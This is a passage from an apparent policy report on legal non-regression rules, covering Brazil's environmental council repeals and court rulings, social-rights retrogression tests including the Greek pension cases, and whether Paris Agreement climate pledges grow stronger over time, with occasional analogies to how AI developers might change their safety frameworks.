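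- Resolution 303 of 2002 defined other protected areas, including mangroves, dunes and a 300-metre coastal strip of restinga, the vegetation that grows on sandy shores.

The council's main reason was that the resolutions overlapped with the 2012 Forest Code. Experts interviewed by Menegassi (2020) replied that the Code requires protection for these areas but lacks the resolutions' detailed criteria. The FPA, the farm caucus in Congress, argued that the Code leaves mangroves and restinga to the states, and that a council should not compete with federal law. The environment ministry's lawyers said the old irrigation rule had once been necessary but had become disproportionate and therefore unconstitutional.

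Congresso em Foco reported that the council voted by majorities of 17 to 2 on reservoirs, 12 to 7 on the coast and 13 to 6 on irrigation. President Jair Bolsonaro had cut the council from 96 seats to 23 the year before, reducing civil society's seats from 23 to four, according to Deutsche Welle (2020). A federal prosecutor who attended without a vote objected that the council had held no public hearings.

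So the government had changed who made the decisions before it changed the rules. An AI company could do the same by replacing the directors who approve changes to its safety framework, so a one-way rule that relies on an internal body should also protect that body's membership.

### Why the Supreme Court restored the rules

Three left-wing parties challenged the repeal in separate cases, ADPF 747, 748 and 749. An ADPF is a claim that a public act violates a fundamental precept of the constitution. The Workers' Party complained that the council had not replaced the resolutions with a text giving equal or greater protection, as Weber (2020) recorded in *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 747*.

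Rosa Weber, the justice in charge of the cases, suspended the repeal on 28 October 2020, which put all three resolutions back into force. *Avanço técnico-científico na jurisprudência do STF* (Vilani, 2022) reports that the full Court unanimously confirmed her order that November and declared the repeal unconstitutional in December 2021. The challengers had interim protection within a month of the vote, even faster than in Brussels.

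In *Voto*, her opinion in ADPF 748, Weber (2022) explains why each repeal was a regression. The government claimed that another resolution already covered irrigation, but she found that it did not deal with licensing irrigation projects. Without Resolution 284, even projects that could significantly alter the environment might escape licensing. For the coastal protections, she read the Forest Code as setting minimum standards, which left the council free to set stricter ones. She also relied on the 1988 coastal management law and Brazil's duties under the Ramsar Convention on wetlands.

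The reservoir rule was harder to defend. Congress had repealed the provision the council had based it on, and the 2012 Code lets licensing authorities decide the width of the protected strip for each reservoir. Weber, the rapporteur, accepted that the rule needed adjusting, but thought the council had left an intolerable gap by repealing it without a replacement. The Court revived the rule for that reason.

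Her central distinction is between removing environmental rules and updating them. She accepted that wanting to simplify environmental law is sometimes legitimate, but not when doing so reduces protection.

As in the Brussels case, those defending the change had little evidence. Property and construction groups warned that a nationwide ban on building in the 300-metre strip threatened the survival of many companies, and the farming confederation predicted a potentially devastating effect on agriculture. Vilani found no specific studies behind either claim and points out that these industries had operated under the resolutions for almost twenty years. The challengers did submit technical evidence, including a report by São Paulo's public prosecutors. But Weber's account of the harm was fairly general, and Vilani calls her treatment of the link between human activity and health superficial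 and abstract. Weber didn't need to be more specific because the council had offered no new rule to compare with the old ones.

### The weaker rule that survived

At the same meeting, the council replaced a 1999 resolution on burning waste in cement kilns. Resolution 499 allowed kilns to burn materials that the old one had excluded, including pesticides and raw household waste. The challengers also contested this resolution and lost.

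Weber noted that operators must first study whether a kiln can safely burn a given waste, and that the resolution limits both persistent pollutants in the waste and emissions from the kiln. Landfills have limited capacity, and she considered controlled incineration an acceptable alternative. She asked whether the new rule was reasonable and proportionate, but did not require it to protect people as well as the 1999 rule had. In the French wetlands case, showing that the ministry's order was reasonable and proportionate would not have been enough to uphold it.

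A Brazilian regulator that wants to lower a standard is therefore more likely to succeed by replacing it with a looser rule than by deleting it. Under a similar test, an AI developer could not delete its security requirements but might rewrite them in weaker terms. A test that required equivalent protection would rule out both changes.

### More room for Congress

Critics consider the Forest Code itself a rollback, but the Supreme Court upheld almost all of it in February 2018. In a passage that Weber quotes, the Court refused to give constitutional status to the previous law's widths for protected strips. It reasoned that doing so would violate the democratic principle and transfer environmental policy to judges. Vilani objects that the Court ignored scientific evidence of the risks. *Análise da aplicação do princípio da vedação de retrocesso ambiental* (2021) concludes that the judges discussed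 non-regression in several passages but never effectively applied it.

In April 2018, however, the Court declared unconstitutional a law passed by Congress that had reduced several protected areas, though it did not annul the law. The law began as a provisional measure, a presidential act that has immediate legal force but needs Congress's approval to last. The Court held that presidents could not use such measures to alter protected areas, and that the changes violated non-regression.

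In May 2026 a majority of the Court allowed the removal of land from Jamanxim National Park for the Ferrogrão railway, although this change had also begun as a provisional measure. According to Vilbert's (2026) summary in *Informativo Estratégico STF nº 1218*, the Court considered the loss of territory insignificant and held that Congress's later approval had cured the procedural defect. The two rulings are hard to reconcile on procedure, since Congress had approved the earlier measure too. The size of the loss may explain the difference. The Belgian test similarly applies only to significant reductions.

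The Court also emphasised that the railway still needs a rigorous environmental licence, an assessment of its cumulative effects and prior consultation with Indigenous communities. The Court could accept a smaller park partly because these other safeguards remained.

### The regional texts

In 2018, Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Escazú Agreement, a treaty on access to environmental information, public participation and access to justice. Under Article 3, each party "shall be guided by" a list of principles, including the "principle of non-regression and principle of progressive realization". Progressive realization means that states should extend the treaty's rights over time.

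The treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, and Brazil had not done so when the Supreme Court ruled on the coastal resolutions. It also requires states only to be guided by a principle when they implement it, which is weaker than a ban on every reduction. Since the treaty mainly concerns procedure, it would have applied more directly to the removal of civil society from Conama than to the width of a protected strip. A committee reviews compliance, but under the treaty it is "non-judicial and non-punitive".

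The Inter-American Court of Human Rights addressed substantive protection in Advisory Opinion OC-32/25, on the climate emergency, which it published in July 2025 at the request of Chile and Colombia. The Court said that a state may weaken climate or environmental policies in a way that affects human rights only in exceptional cases, and that it must justify doing so by objective criteria and show that it is necessary and proportionate. This test is closer to the Belgian one than to the French one.

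An advisory opinion from the Inter-American Court interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, which binds its parties, including Brazil, but the opinion does not order any particular state to act. The Court expects national judges to take its interpretations into account, and they sometimes do. Weber, for example, cited the Court's 2017 opinion on the environment when she voted to restore the coastal rules.

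### Mexico: a new decree after a defeat

A court ruling achieves little if the government can quickly undo its effect. In November 2021 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, declared federal infrastructure projects matters of public interest and national security. He told agencies to give the projects provisional permits within five working days, which weakened the requirement to assess environmental damage before construction.

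One of these projects was the Maya Train, a railway around the Yucatán peninsula. In 2022 a federal judge halted work on a section through the jungle south of Cancún, where construction had begun without environmental authorisation. Work resumed that July after the government invoked national security. The national transparency institute had challenged the 2021 declaration to defend access to public information, and in May 2023 the Mexican Supreme Court struck it down. The same day, the president issued a new decree giving national-security status to the Maya Train and several other projects. The first trains ran that December.

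The Supreme Court case concerned transparency rather than non-regression, but Mexico had ratified Escazú, which protects the right of access to information. Neither the treaty nor the ruling stopped the railway. An AI developer's one-way rule would have the same weakness if the company could invoke national security without anyone checking whether the claim was true.

### The 2025 licensing law

In August 2025 Brazil adopted a General Environmental Licensing Law, Law 15.190, which critics had called the "devastation bill". President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed it but vetoed 63 provisions. Congress overturned most of the vetoes that November, and Particle.news' *Brazil's New Environmental Licensing Law Takes Effect as Supreme Court Reviews Challenges* notes that this restored provisions easing procedures and expanding simplified licensing. One of them lets developers of medium-impact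 projects obtain a licence without a full prior review by declaring that they will meet preset conditions. In December 2025, Law 15.300 created a special licence for projects the government considers strategic.

In November 2026, 312 public prosecutors asked the Supreme Court to strike down parts of the two laws. As josuejr54 (2026) reported in *Mais de 300 membros do Ministério Público pedem ao STF suspensão*, they object to several changes besides self-licensing and the special licence:

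- More activities need no licence at all.
- Some licences renew automatically.
- Assessments leave out indirect and cumulative effects.
- Bodies that protect traditional peoples and conservation areas have less say.
- Controls on clearing vegetation in the Atlantic Forest are weaker.

The objection about cumulative effects matters for the Jamanxim ruling, which relied on the licensing process to assess them. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 15.190, de 8 de agosto de 2025* (2025) also repeals parts of the 1988 coastal management law that Weber had cited in defence of the mangrove rules. Several modest reductions can therefore do more damage together than a court would notice by judging each one separately.

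Three political parties, Rede, PSOL and the Greens, have challenged the law, according to Senado Notícias' *STF julga este mês ações questionando Lei Geral do Licenciamento Ambiental* (2026). In its *Ação Declaratória de Constitucionalidade* (2026), the construction industry's national chamber (CBIC), which also defended the 2020 repeal, has asked the Court to declare the whole law constitutional.

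The challengers have a harder task than in 2020 because Congress passed this law, and it replaced the old licensing rules instead of leaving a gap. The Forest Code and cement-kiln rulings both suggest that the Court may accept much of the law. In early December 2026 the Court also upheld licence exemptions for low-risk activities under a different law (InfoMoney, *STF valida dispensa de licenças ambientais para atividades de baixo risco*, 2026). The challengers can still argue that the 2025 law goes well beyond low-risk activities.

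The Court began judging the law on 12 August 2026 (Santos 2026, *Brazil's Top Court Begins Judging Its Environmental Licensing Law*) but postponed its decision that month. It then scheduled a joint trial of the cases for 27 November, but took it off the agenda without announcing a new date. The law took effect on 4 February 2026 without any interim suspension, so authorities can license projects under it while the cases are pending. If the Court strikes down some of the new rules, it may be too late to undo the damage from projects already built.

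## Social rights: when a state may cut back

Governments can run short of money for pensions, health care and housing, so international law lets states reduce social rights in some circumstances, but they are expected to justify doing so. The UN committee that oversees the main treaty on these rights has drawn up a detailed list of what it looks for in a justification. In Europe, Greek pensioners won a case on similar grounds over pension cuts made in 2010 and 2011, largely because their government had not studied what the cuts would do.

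### Why the treaty asks for gradual progress

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which took effect in 1976, requires only progressive realization from each state, using the maximum of its available resources, because a poor country cannot build all the hospitals it needs in a year. The companion treaty on civil and political rights requires states to respect those rights immediately, since a government can stop torturing people at once.

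The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights explained in *General comment No. 3* (1990) that this wording gives states necessary flexibility but still obliges them to move as quickly and effectively as possible. "Any deliberately retrogressive measures", meaning deliberate steps backward, would require the most careful consideration, and the state would have to justify them by reference to all the rights in the Covenant and to its full use of the resources it has. A government might defend a cut to housing subsidies by showing that it needed the money for hospitals, but it would struggle to do so if it had left obvious revenue uncollected.

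The whole doctrine comes from this one sentence. Warwick (2019), in *Unwinding retrogression*, found that the committee did not return to the idea until 1999, but then included it in nearly every general comment (its published interpretations of the Covenant). He counts nine versions, some of which differ on fundamental points.

### The justification test

The fullest version is in the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 19* (2008), on social security. It sets up a strong presumption that the Covenant prohibits retrogressive measures. A state that takes one has to prove that it first considered all the alternatives with the greatest care. The committee then looks at six matters:

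1. Did the state have a reasonable justification?
2. Did it examine alternatives comprehensively?
3. Did the affected groups genuinely participate in examining the measures and the alternatives?
4. Do the measures discriminate, directly or indirectly?
5. Will they have a sustained impact on the right, affect acquired rights unreasonably, or deprive anyone of the minimum essential level of social security?
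6. Did anyone at the national level review the measures independently?

Suppose a government wants to cut unemployment benefit by a tenth to reduce its deficit. The deficit may be a reasonable justification, but the government would also have to show that it had seriously considered other options, such as raising taxes. It would have to consult unemployed people while the decision could still be changed. A uniform cut could discriminate indirectly if it fell mainly on women, and even a cut that didn't discriminate could go too far if it left some people unable to afford food. A national audit office might carry out the independent review.

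Items 2, 3 and 6 concern how the government reached its decision, so it could satisfy all three and still make the cut it first planned. The committee does not say how many items a state must satisfy or how much each counts. Belgium's two-step test is simpler and does not prescribe a procedure. Most of the six items would also make sense for an AI company that wants to loosen its safety framework.

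The fifth item refers to the minimum core, the basic level of each right that every state must ensure. For social security, this means benefits that let people obtain at least essential health care, basic shelter, water and sanitation, food and the most basic forms of education. A state that fails to provide this may plead a lack of resources, but it must show that it made every effort to meet these needs first. The committee adds that a state can protect vulnerable people with fairly cheap, targeted programmes even in a severe recession.

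The committee treats a state's deliberate cut into the core as a violation. Warwick compares this to strict liability, because the state can't rely on the usual justifications.

### The 2012 letter on austerity

By 2012, many governments had responded to the financial crisis with austerity, or cuts and tax rises meant to reduce their deficits. On 16 May the committee's chair, Ariranga Pillay, wrote to all the states in the Covenant. The letter accepted that some adjustments are "at times inevitable" and set four conditions for them:

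- The policy is temporary and covers only the period of crisis.
- It is necessary and proportionate, in the sense that any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm social rights more.
- It does not discriminate, and it includes all possible measures, including taxes, to limit inequality and protect disadvantaged people from bearing a disproportionate share of the burden.
- It identifies the minimum core of the rights and protects it at all times.

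*Socio-economic rights during economic crises* (Warwick 2016) argues that these conditions are more lenient than the earlier test. Warwick counts four conditions, where the committee used to examine about eight factors. Two of the four, non-discrimination and the minimum core, already bound states even when they were not making cuts. The letter does not mention participation by affected groups or independent review. Warwick also objects that the letter creates an exception for emergencies without settling who declares an emergency or when it ends.

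The letter allows only temporary cuts. On this point it is stricter than General Comment 19, which counts a lasting impact against a measure but does not rule out permanent cuts. The second condition would also be very demanding if the committee took it literally, since few governments could prove that every other policy would have done more harm. Warwick thinks the committee more likely meant that states should weigh cuts against the needs of the economy, with due regard for social rights. When the committee reviewed Iceland later that year, it shortened the condition to "necessary and proportionate". On Warwick's reading, a government can defend a cut by citing an economic benefit, though such benefits are easy to claim and very hard to measure.

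### The Greek pension cuts

Greece cut pensions through a series of laws between May 2010 and October 2011, while it was borrowing from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund. In January 2012 a pensioners' federation complained to the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors the European Social Charter. Article 12 of the 1961 Charter commits states to "endeavour to raise progressively the system of social security to a higher level", a duty much like the Covenant's. The complaint by the Federation of employed pensioners of Greece (IKA-ETAM) (2012) set out the main changes:

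| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Christmas bonus | About a month's pension | €400 |
| Easter and holiday bonuses | About half a month's pension each | €200 each |
| Main pension, aged 55 or over | Paid in full | 20% off the part above €1,200 a month |
| Main pension, under 55 | Paid in full | 40% off the part above €1,000 a month |
| Auxiliary pension, employees' fund | Paid in full | About 30% less, but at least €150 |
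| Solidarity levy | None | 3% to 14% on monthly pensions of €1,400 or more |

Some groups, such as people with disabilities, were exempt from certain cuts. Pensioners under 60 generally lost the bonuses altogether. The government also tightened the conditions for a benefit paid to pensioners with very low incomes. According to the federation, nearly 20,000 people lost it because their incomes were now too high, and another 12,000 because the authorities could not determine whether they qualified.

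Changes that could look modest individually added up. On the federation's figures, a 62-year-old with a main pension of €1,300 a month and an auxiliary pension of €300 a month from the employees' fund lost only €20 a month from the main pension. This person also lost €1,800 a year in bonuses and about €90 a month from the auxiliary pension. The total loss was roughly €3,100 from a yearly income of €21,800, or 14%.

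The European Committee found that Greece's pension cuts violated the Charter. The Council of Europe Committee of Ministers' *Federation of employed pensioners of Greece (IKA–ETAM) v. Greece* (2014), a draft resolution for the governments that follow up such decisions, sets out the reasoning. The European Committee considered several of the cuts acceptable on their own, including the smaller bonuses, the reductions in fairly high pensions and the restrictions on people young enough to keep working. But together, the cuts were bound to significantly worsen many pensioners' living conditions, which the government did not dispute.

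The European Committee also accepted that Greece was in a serious economic crisis and had to act urgently. Greece lost because of what it had failed to do before cutting:

- It had not carried out even a minimum of research into how the cuts would affect vulnerable groups.
- It had not discussed the available studies with pensioners' organisations.
- It had not looked into whether other measures could limit the combined effect on pensioners.
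- It had not shown that it had tried to keep sufficient protection for the most vulnerable.

Greece mainly failed the UN list's criteria on alternatives and participation. The federation had suggested alternatives such as higher taxes on capital, action against tax fraud and better use of state property, which it valued at about €400 billion. The European Committee did not have to decide whether these would have raised enough money, because the government had not investigated them.

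Greece told the other governments that its obligations to its lenders required restrictive budgets. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2016) later stated that loan conditions would violate the Covenant if they obliged a state to take unjustifiable retrogressive measures. A borrower therefore cannot excuse a cut just by showing that a lender demanded it.

The pensioners won their case but did not get their money back. Greece reported that since January 2013 it had guaranteed pensions below €1,000 a month, while cutting larger ones by 5% to 20%. The draft resolution noted this and looked forward to hearing that Greece had brought the situation into line with the Charter.

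### The reform that passed

In 2018 another group, retired telecommunications workers, brought a complaint about later pension laws. They objected that Greece had not repaid the earlier cuts and had made new ones (Council of Europe, *Decisions adopted by the European Committee of Social Rights*, 2022). In May 2022 the European Committee found no violation.

The Government of Greece's *Addendum to the 6th National Report* (2023) quotes the European Committee's reasons. The Committee's earlier findings had rested on the lack of research and consultation, which Greece seemed to have corrected "at least to some extent" before its 2016 reform. Greece had commissioned or carried out extensive preparatory work, including an actuarial study in 2015. Reviewers from the International Labour Organization had judged the study's methods sound and its findings reliable.

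The study was only part of the difference, because the European Committee also concluded that the 2016 reform had reduced existing inequalities and put the pension system on a firmer footing. We cannot tell whether equally good research would have made the cuts of 2010 and 2011 acceptable, which threatened to impoverish a large number of people. Taken literally, the first condition of the UN letter permits only temporary cuts, so it would have blocked the 2016 reform, which was meant to be a lasting repair.

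Discrimination mattered more in a separate Greek case, about a February 2012 law that lowered the minimum wage for workers under 25. The European Committee called the reduction "excessive" and found it discriminated by age, according to Agence Europe's *European Committee of Social Rights criticises reduction in minimum wage for under-25s*. The Committee published its decision in July 2017, more than five years after the law.

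### Measuring a step back

Reviewers may struggle to establish that protection has fallen. Warwick's 2019 article builds on a distinction by Aoife Nolan, Nicholas Lusiani and Christian Courtis between steps back on paper and steps back in practice, which roughly match the measure-level and outcome-level tests. A lawyer can spot the repeal of a social housing guarantee by comparing the old and new laws. But if the law stays the same while demand outgrows the supply of homes, somebody has to collect evidence over several years and show that the government is responsible. Governments have little reason to gather embarrassing figures, so the work often falls to charities. The UN committee did find a step back in practice in a Spanish housing case, but the applicant had spent twelve years applying unsuccessfully for social housing.

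The word "deliberately" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the state chose the measure, or that it chose the measure in order to reduce protection. Most scholars Warwick cites favour the second reading, which would exempt nearly every government. The British government, for example, chose its austerity policies but argued that they were justified and disputed that they did harm. No public evidence shows that it set out to lower living standards.

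### Deference and delay

Courts often give governments wide discretion in a crisis. In *Koufaki and ADEDY v. Greece* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights declared inadmissible a challenge to Greek wage and pension cuts. The case concerned the right to property, and the judges largely left the Greek legislature to choose how to reduce spending. There is a reasonable case for such deference, since judges do not have to balance the budget, but it leaves little protection when governments are most likely to cut. The European Committee of Social Rights avoided this problem by asking whether the government had properly studied the cuts before making them, without deciding how much it could save.

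The UN committee is slow as well as cautious. It has about six hours to question a state on at least five years of policy. For wealthy OECD countries, the average gap between the two most recent examinations was 9.7 years. Ireland began its austerity measures in 2008 but did not face the committee until 2015. A government can therefore call a cut temporary and keep it for years before the UN checks.

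Even a successful challenge may come too late for most people affected. A Greek court eventually declared the solidarity levy on pensions unconstitutional, but pensioners who had not already challenged it could not recover what they had paid. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint in *Frantzeskaki v. Greece* (2019).

### What a list of reasons can do

Defenders of the test can reply that it improves decisions even if it seldom blocks them. A minister who expects to be asked about alternatives has a reason to look for some, and may find one that does less damage. The test also lets affected groups point to specific failures, which is more useful than a general claim that a cut is unfair. Warwick criticises the doctrine but values it for tying states to what they have already achieved and making them justify any retreat.

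The Greek cases give this argument some support. The government made its first cuts without studying their effects and lost the complaints brought against them. It later prepared a reform with research that outside experts approved. The complaints may have contributed to this change, but Greece also had several more years to prepare, and its lenders presumably wanted reliable figures too.

The argument depends on someone asking the state for its reasons. In the five years after the financial crisis, the UN committee mentioned retrogression only nine times in its conclusions on individual states. The committee sends each state a list of questions before examining it, and Warwick found that only three of 207 lists explicitly asked about potentially retrogressive measures. Greece and Portugal, two of the three states asked, replied with general accounts of their situation that did not address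 retrogression. The European procedure worked better because the pensioners could bring the complaint themselves and the government had to answer it.

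## The Paris Agreement: pledges that must grow stronger

The Paris Agreement of 2015 goes further than the non-regression rules of France, Belgium and Brazil because it calls for countries to strengthen their climate pledges over time. But governments write their own pledges, and no international body can reject one for being too weak. Many governments have promised more, yet countries' combined pledges still fall far short of what the treaty's temperature goal requires.

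### How the pledges work

Each party to the agreement submits a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a plan for how far it will limit its greenhouse gas emissions. The country chooses its target and how to express it. Many promise a percentage cut from a past year's emissions, others promise a cut from a forecast of what they would otherwise emit, and some promise only to emit less per unit of economic output. Developing countries often add a target that depends on foreign money or technology.

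Parties must submit new NDCs every five years, and the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) keeps them in a public registry. Two years before each round is due, governments carry out a global stocktake, which assesses their collective progress, not that of individual countries, and should inform the next pledges. The first one, in 2023, concluded that the world was not on track and that emissions had to fall 60% below 2019 levels by 2035 to limit warming to 1.5°C.

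### Does "will" mean "must"?

Three provisions of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* deal with changes to pledges:

- Article 3 says that the efforts of all parties "will represent a progression over time".
- Article 4.3 says that each new NDC "will represent a progression beyond" the party's "then current" one. It should also reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", given its circumstances.
- Under Article 4.11, a party "may at any time adjust" its existing NDC "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition".

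Treaties normally use "shall" for a legal duty, as the Paris Agreement does when it requires an NDC every five years. "Will" might express only a hope, and some governments argued for that reading before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court.

In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the ICJ disagreed, holding that "will" is prescriptive here and that a party's NDCs must become more demanding over time. Governments also have limited discretion over the content. They must exercise stringent due diligence, doing their utmost to put forward a pledge that reflects their highest possible ambition. Failing to submit an NDC breaches the agreement, but missing its target does not if the country made its best efforts to reach it.

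Advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one does not define a progression. A country could claim progression by raising its percentage target, covering more gases or replacing a target per unit of output with a fixed limit. Bansard, who leads a team reporting on UN environmental talks, points out that "highest possible ambition" also varies with each country's responsibilities and capabilities. Governments would have to work out what that phrase means in practice before anyone could assess an NDC against it.

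At COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the parties could not agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, so the item moves to the next session (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). The conference's main political text also collapsed after the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a version that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels (Carbon Brief, 2026, *COP31*). An early draft, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), had urged late countries to submit NDCs "demonstrating progression and highest possible ambition". In the UNFCCC draft of 19 November, the paragraph on late submissions asked only that countries send them as soon as possible.

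The agreement also leaves open who decides whether a pledge is strong enough. Its compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it cannot strike down a weak pledge as the Belgian Constitutional Court struck down the Brussels postponement.

### The 2020–21 round

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly comparison of pledges with the cuts needed to meet the temperature goal. For its 2021 report, UNEP examined the new or updated NDCs of 120 countries. About half would lead to lower emissions in 2030 than the pledges they replaced. Just under a fifth would not, because the government had repeated or weakened its target. UNEP could not make the comparison for the remaining third. Together with some further announcements, the new pledges lowered projected emissions in 2030 by 7.5%, but limiting warming to 2°C would have required a 30% cut.

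### The 2025 round

According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025), 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting their pledges. By 18 November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, 167 parties had submitted one.

These pledges are harder to sort into stronger, repeated and weaker ones, because most set a target for a new year, 2035. Only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets by September 2025. A country that expects its emissions to fall can easily make its 2035 target look like a progression. New Zealand, for example, had promised a 50% cut by 2030 and now promises 51% to 55% by 2035, which at the lower end adds one percentage point in five years.

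Several organisations have estimated how far global emissions would fall if countries kept their pledges. Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop* (2025) reported the UNFCCC secretariat's first full estimate, and Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reported the secretariat's latest estimate. *The new NDCs for 2035* is a study by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, and Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) covers UNEP's most recent report.

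| Assessor | Date | New pledges counted | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC secretariat | November 2025 | 113 parties | About 12% from 2019 |
| PBL | June 2026 | 104 parties with 2035 targets | 8–9% from 2019, or 11–12% with conditional targets |
| UNEP | October 2026 | About two thirds of countries | 11–15% from 2025 |
| UNFCCC secretariat | October 2026 | 154 parties | 6% from 2019, or 9% with conditional targets |

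The secretariat's estimate halved in a year, but this does not mean that countries halved their pledges. In 2025 the secretariat had to model many pledges that had not yet arrived, and it still counted the United States, which has since left the agreement. UNEP's figure looks better partly because it measures cuts from 2025. Emissions were higher then than in 2019, so reaching the same final level counts as a larger cut.

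Warming projections have barely improved. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that fully implementing the pledges would lead to 2.3–2.5°C of warming this century, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. However, changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. UNEP's October 2026 estimate was 2.6°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent research group Climate Action Tracker, also projects 2.6°C under the 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as the year before.

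Each pledge can therefore be stronger than the last while the world falls further behind. PBL found that the gap between the pledges and the cuts needed is larger for 2035 than for 2030, because the necessary cuts grow faster than the promised ones. It also compared the pledges of 14 G20 economies with several ways of dividing the global effort. Only five matched any of the divisions consistent with 1.5°C, but almost all matched at least one consistent with staying below 2°C. Most governments can therefore choose a method that makes their pledge look adequate.

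### Brazil: the same percentage, but more emissions

In its first NDC, Brazil promised to cut emissions by 37% from 2005 levels by 2025, and gave 43% by 2030 as an indicative figure. In December 2020 the government confirmed both percentages but adopted a newer inventory, which raised the estimate of 2005 emissions from 2.1 billion tonnes to about 2.8 billion. Because the target was a percentage of 2005 emissions, the amount Brazil could emit in 2030 rose by a third.

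| Pledge | Estimate of 2005 emissions (billion tonnes) | Cut by 2030 | Emissions allowed in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.1 | 43% | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 2.8 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 2.56 | 50% | 1.28 |
| 2023 | 2.56 | 53% | 1.2 |

A 43% cut leaves 57% of baseline emissions, which is 1.2 billion if the baseline is 2.1 billion and 1.6 billion if it is 2.8 billion. The government could have kept its original limit by raising the cut from 43% to 57%. The 2022 pledge sounded much more ambitious than the first but still allowed slightly more emissions. Six young Brazilians challenged the 2020 change in court in 2021, and a new government restored the original limit in 2023.

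The recalculation has some merit, because countries should use the best data they have and deforestation emissions are difficult to measure. If a better method raised the estimates for every year by a third, keeping the old limit in tonnes would force a country to make deeper real cuts than it had promised. But in that case the government should recalculate recent emissions by the same method and show that the required effort has not changed, which simply repeating the percentage does not do.

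UNEP handled a recent change to its own yardstick better. It used to measure pledges against a path to 1.5°C that assumed deep cuts from 2020. Those cuts did not happen, so its 2026 report uses a path that starts in 2025 and accepts a higher peak in warming. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a partial reprint, shows that this reduces the gap for 2035 from 25 billion tonnes to 16 billion, even though no country has promised to emit less. UNEP published both figures, so readers can see how much of the change comes from the yardstick. When AI developers revise the tests behind a capability threshold, they could likewise report a model's results on both the old and new versions.

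### Mexico: a court suspends the pledge

Mexico's 2016 pledge was to emit 22% less in 2030 than it would without new policies. In December 2020 it kept the 22% but raised its forecast of emissions without those policies from 973 to 991 million tonnes, which increased permitted emissions from about 759 to 773 million tonnes. The increase was much smaller than Brazil's, but this type of baseline is easier to abuse, because a government can weaken its target just by predicting higher emissions.

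Greenpeace Mexico sued, arguing that the weaker pledge violated the right to a healthy environment. In 2021 a federal court suspended the new NDC and restored the 2016 version while the case continued. The following year Mexico submitted a stronger pledge of 35%. We cannot be sure the lawsuit caused the improvement, since Mexico was also under diplomatic pressure before that year's climate conference.

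### Leaving the agreement

A government that no longer wants its pledge can also withdraw from the agreement. Article 28 lets a country give one year's notice once the agreement has been in force for it for three years. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Its last pledge, made in December 2024, was to cut emissions by 61–66% from 2005 levels by 2035.

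In 2017, before the first American withdrawal, some members of the Trump administration wanted to stay in the agreement with a weaker pledge. Others replied that Article 4.11 only lets countries adjust their pledges upwards, so the United States would have to leave. Susan Biniaz, a former State Department lawyer who had helped negotiate the agreement, and the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky argued that a country could lawfully lower its target, since the text encourages stronger pledges without forbidding weaker ones. President Trump had campaigned against the agreement and might have left anyway. But under strict one-way rules, a member who would have stayed with a weaker commitment may leave and have none.

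Canada had already left a stricter treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding limits for developed countries. Canada's emissions were far above its limit when it announced its withdrawal in 2011. An AI developer can leave a voluntary scheme more easily than either country left its treaty, and usually doesn't have to give a year's notice.

### Do governments promise less because pledges can only rise?

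Under Article 4.3, each pledge is the baseline for the next, so a government that promises a lot now will have to promise even more in five years. This gives it a reason to pledge less than it could deliver. Countries do something similar in trade when they promise tariff ceilings well above the tariffs they charge.

Some governments seem to have written their pledges this way. Turkey's first pledge allowed it to emit 929 million tonnes in 2030, roughly double its emissions at the time. In 2023 it lowered the limit to 695 million. That was a large progression on paper, but Turkey was then emitting only about 560 million. India promised in 2015 that 40% of its electricity capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030. It reached that level in 2021, raised the target to 50% and reached that in 2025.

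Other pledges have been similarly weak. In 2019 UNEP projected that India, Russia and Turkey would each emit over 15% less in 2030 than their pledges allowed. Reviewing UNEP's 2026 findings, the climate scientist Rogelj (2026) observes that countries on track to meet their targets have typically set them much weaker than current trends imply. When a target allows more emissions than Climate Action Tracker expects under current policies, the tracker ignores the target and uses its own projection.

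Governments may have set weak targets because they made bad forecasts, rather than because the progression duty led them to hold back. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic predictions, so a pledge that seemed demanding in 2015 could have become easy by 2021. This explanation fits India fairly well, but it fits Turkey's 2023 pledge less well because the government set the new limit far above the country's emissions at the time.

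Domestic politics may explain the ambition of countries' pledges better than the progression duty does. *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum, 2020) compared countries' first pledges and found that democracies and countries vulnerable to climate change tended to promise more, while countries with large coal revenues tended to promise less. All of them faced the same progression duty, so it cannot by itself explain these differences, and a coal-producing country would probably have made a weak pledge under any rule.

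A survey also gives indirect evidence that the progression duty has not made governments cautious. *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg, 2022) surveyed 829 experts from diplomacy and science, who thought that the countries with the boldest pledges, especially in Europe, were also the most likely to keep them. If the duty made governments cautious, the effect should be strongest in those that take their promises seriously, yet these governments made the boldest pledges. The evidence is only indirect because European governments might have pledged even more without the duty.

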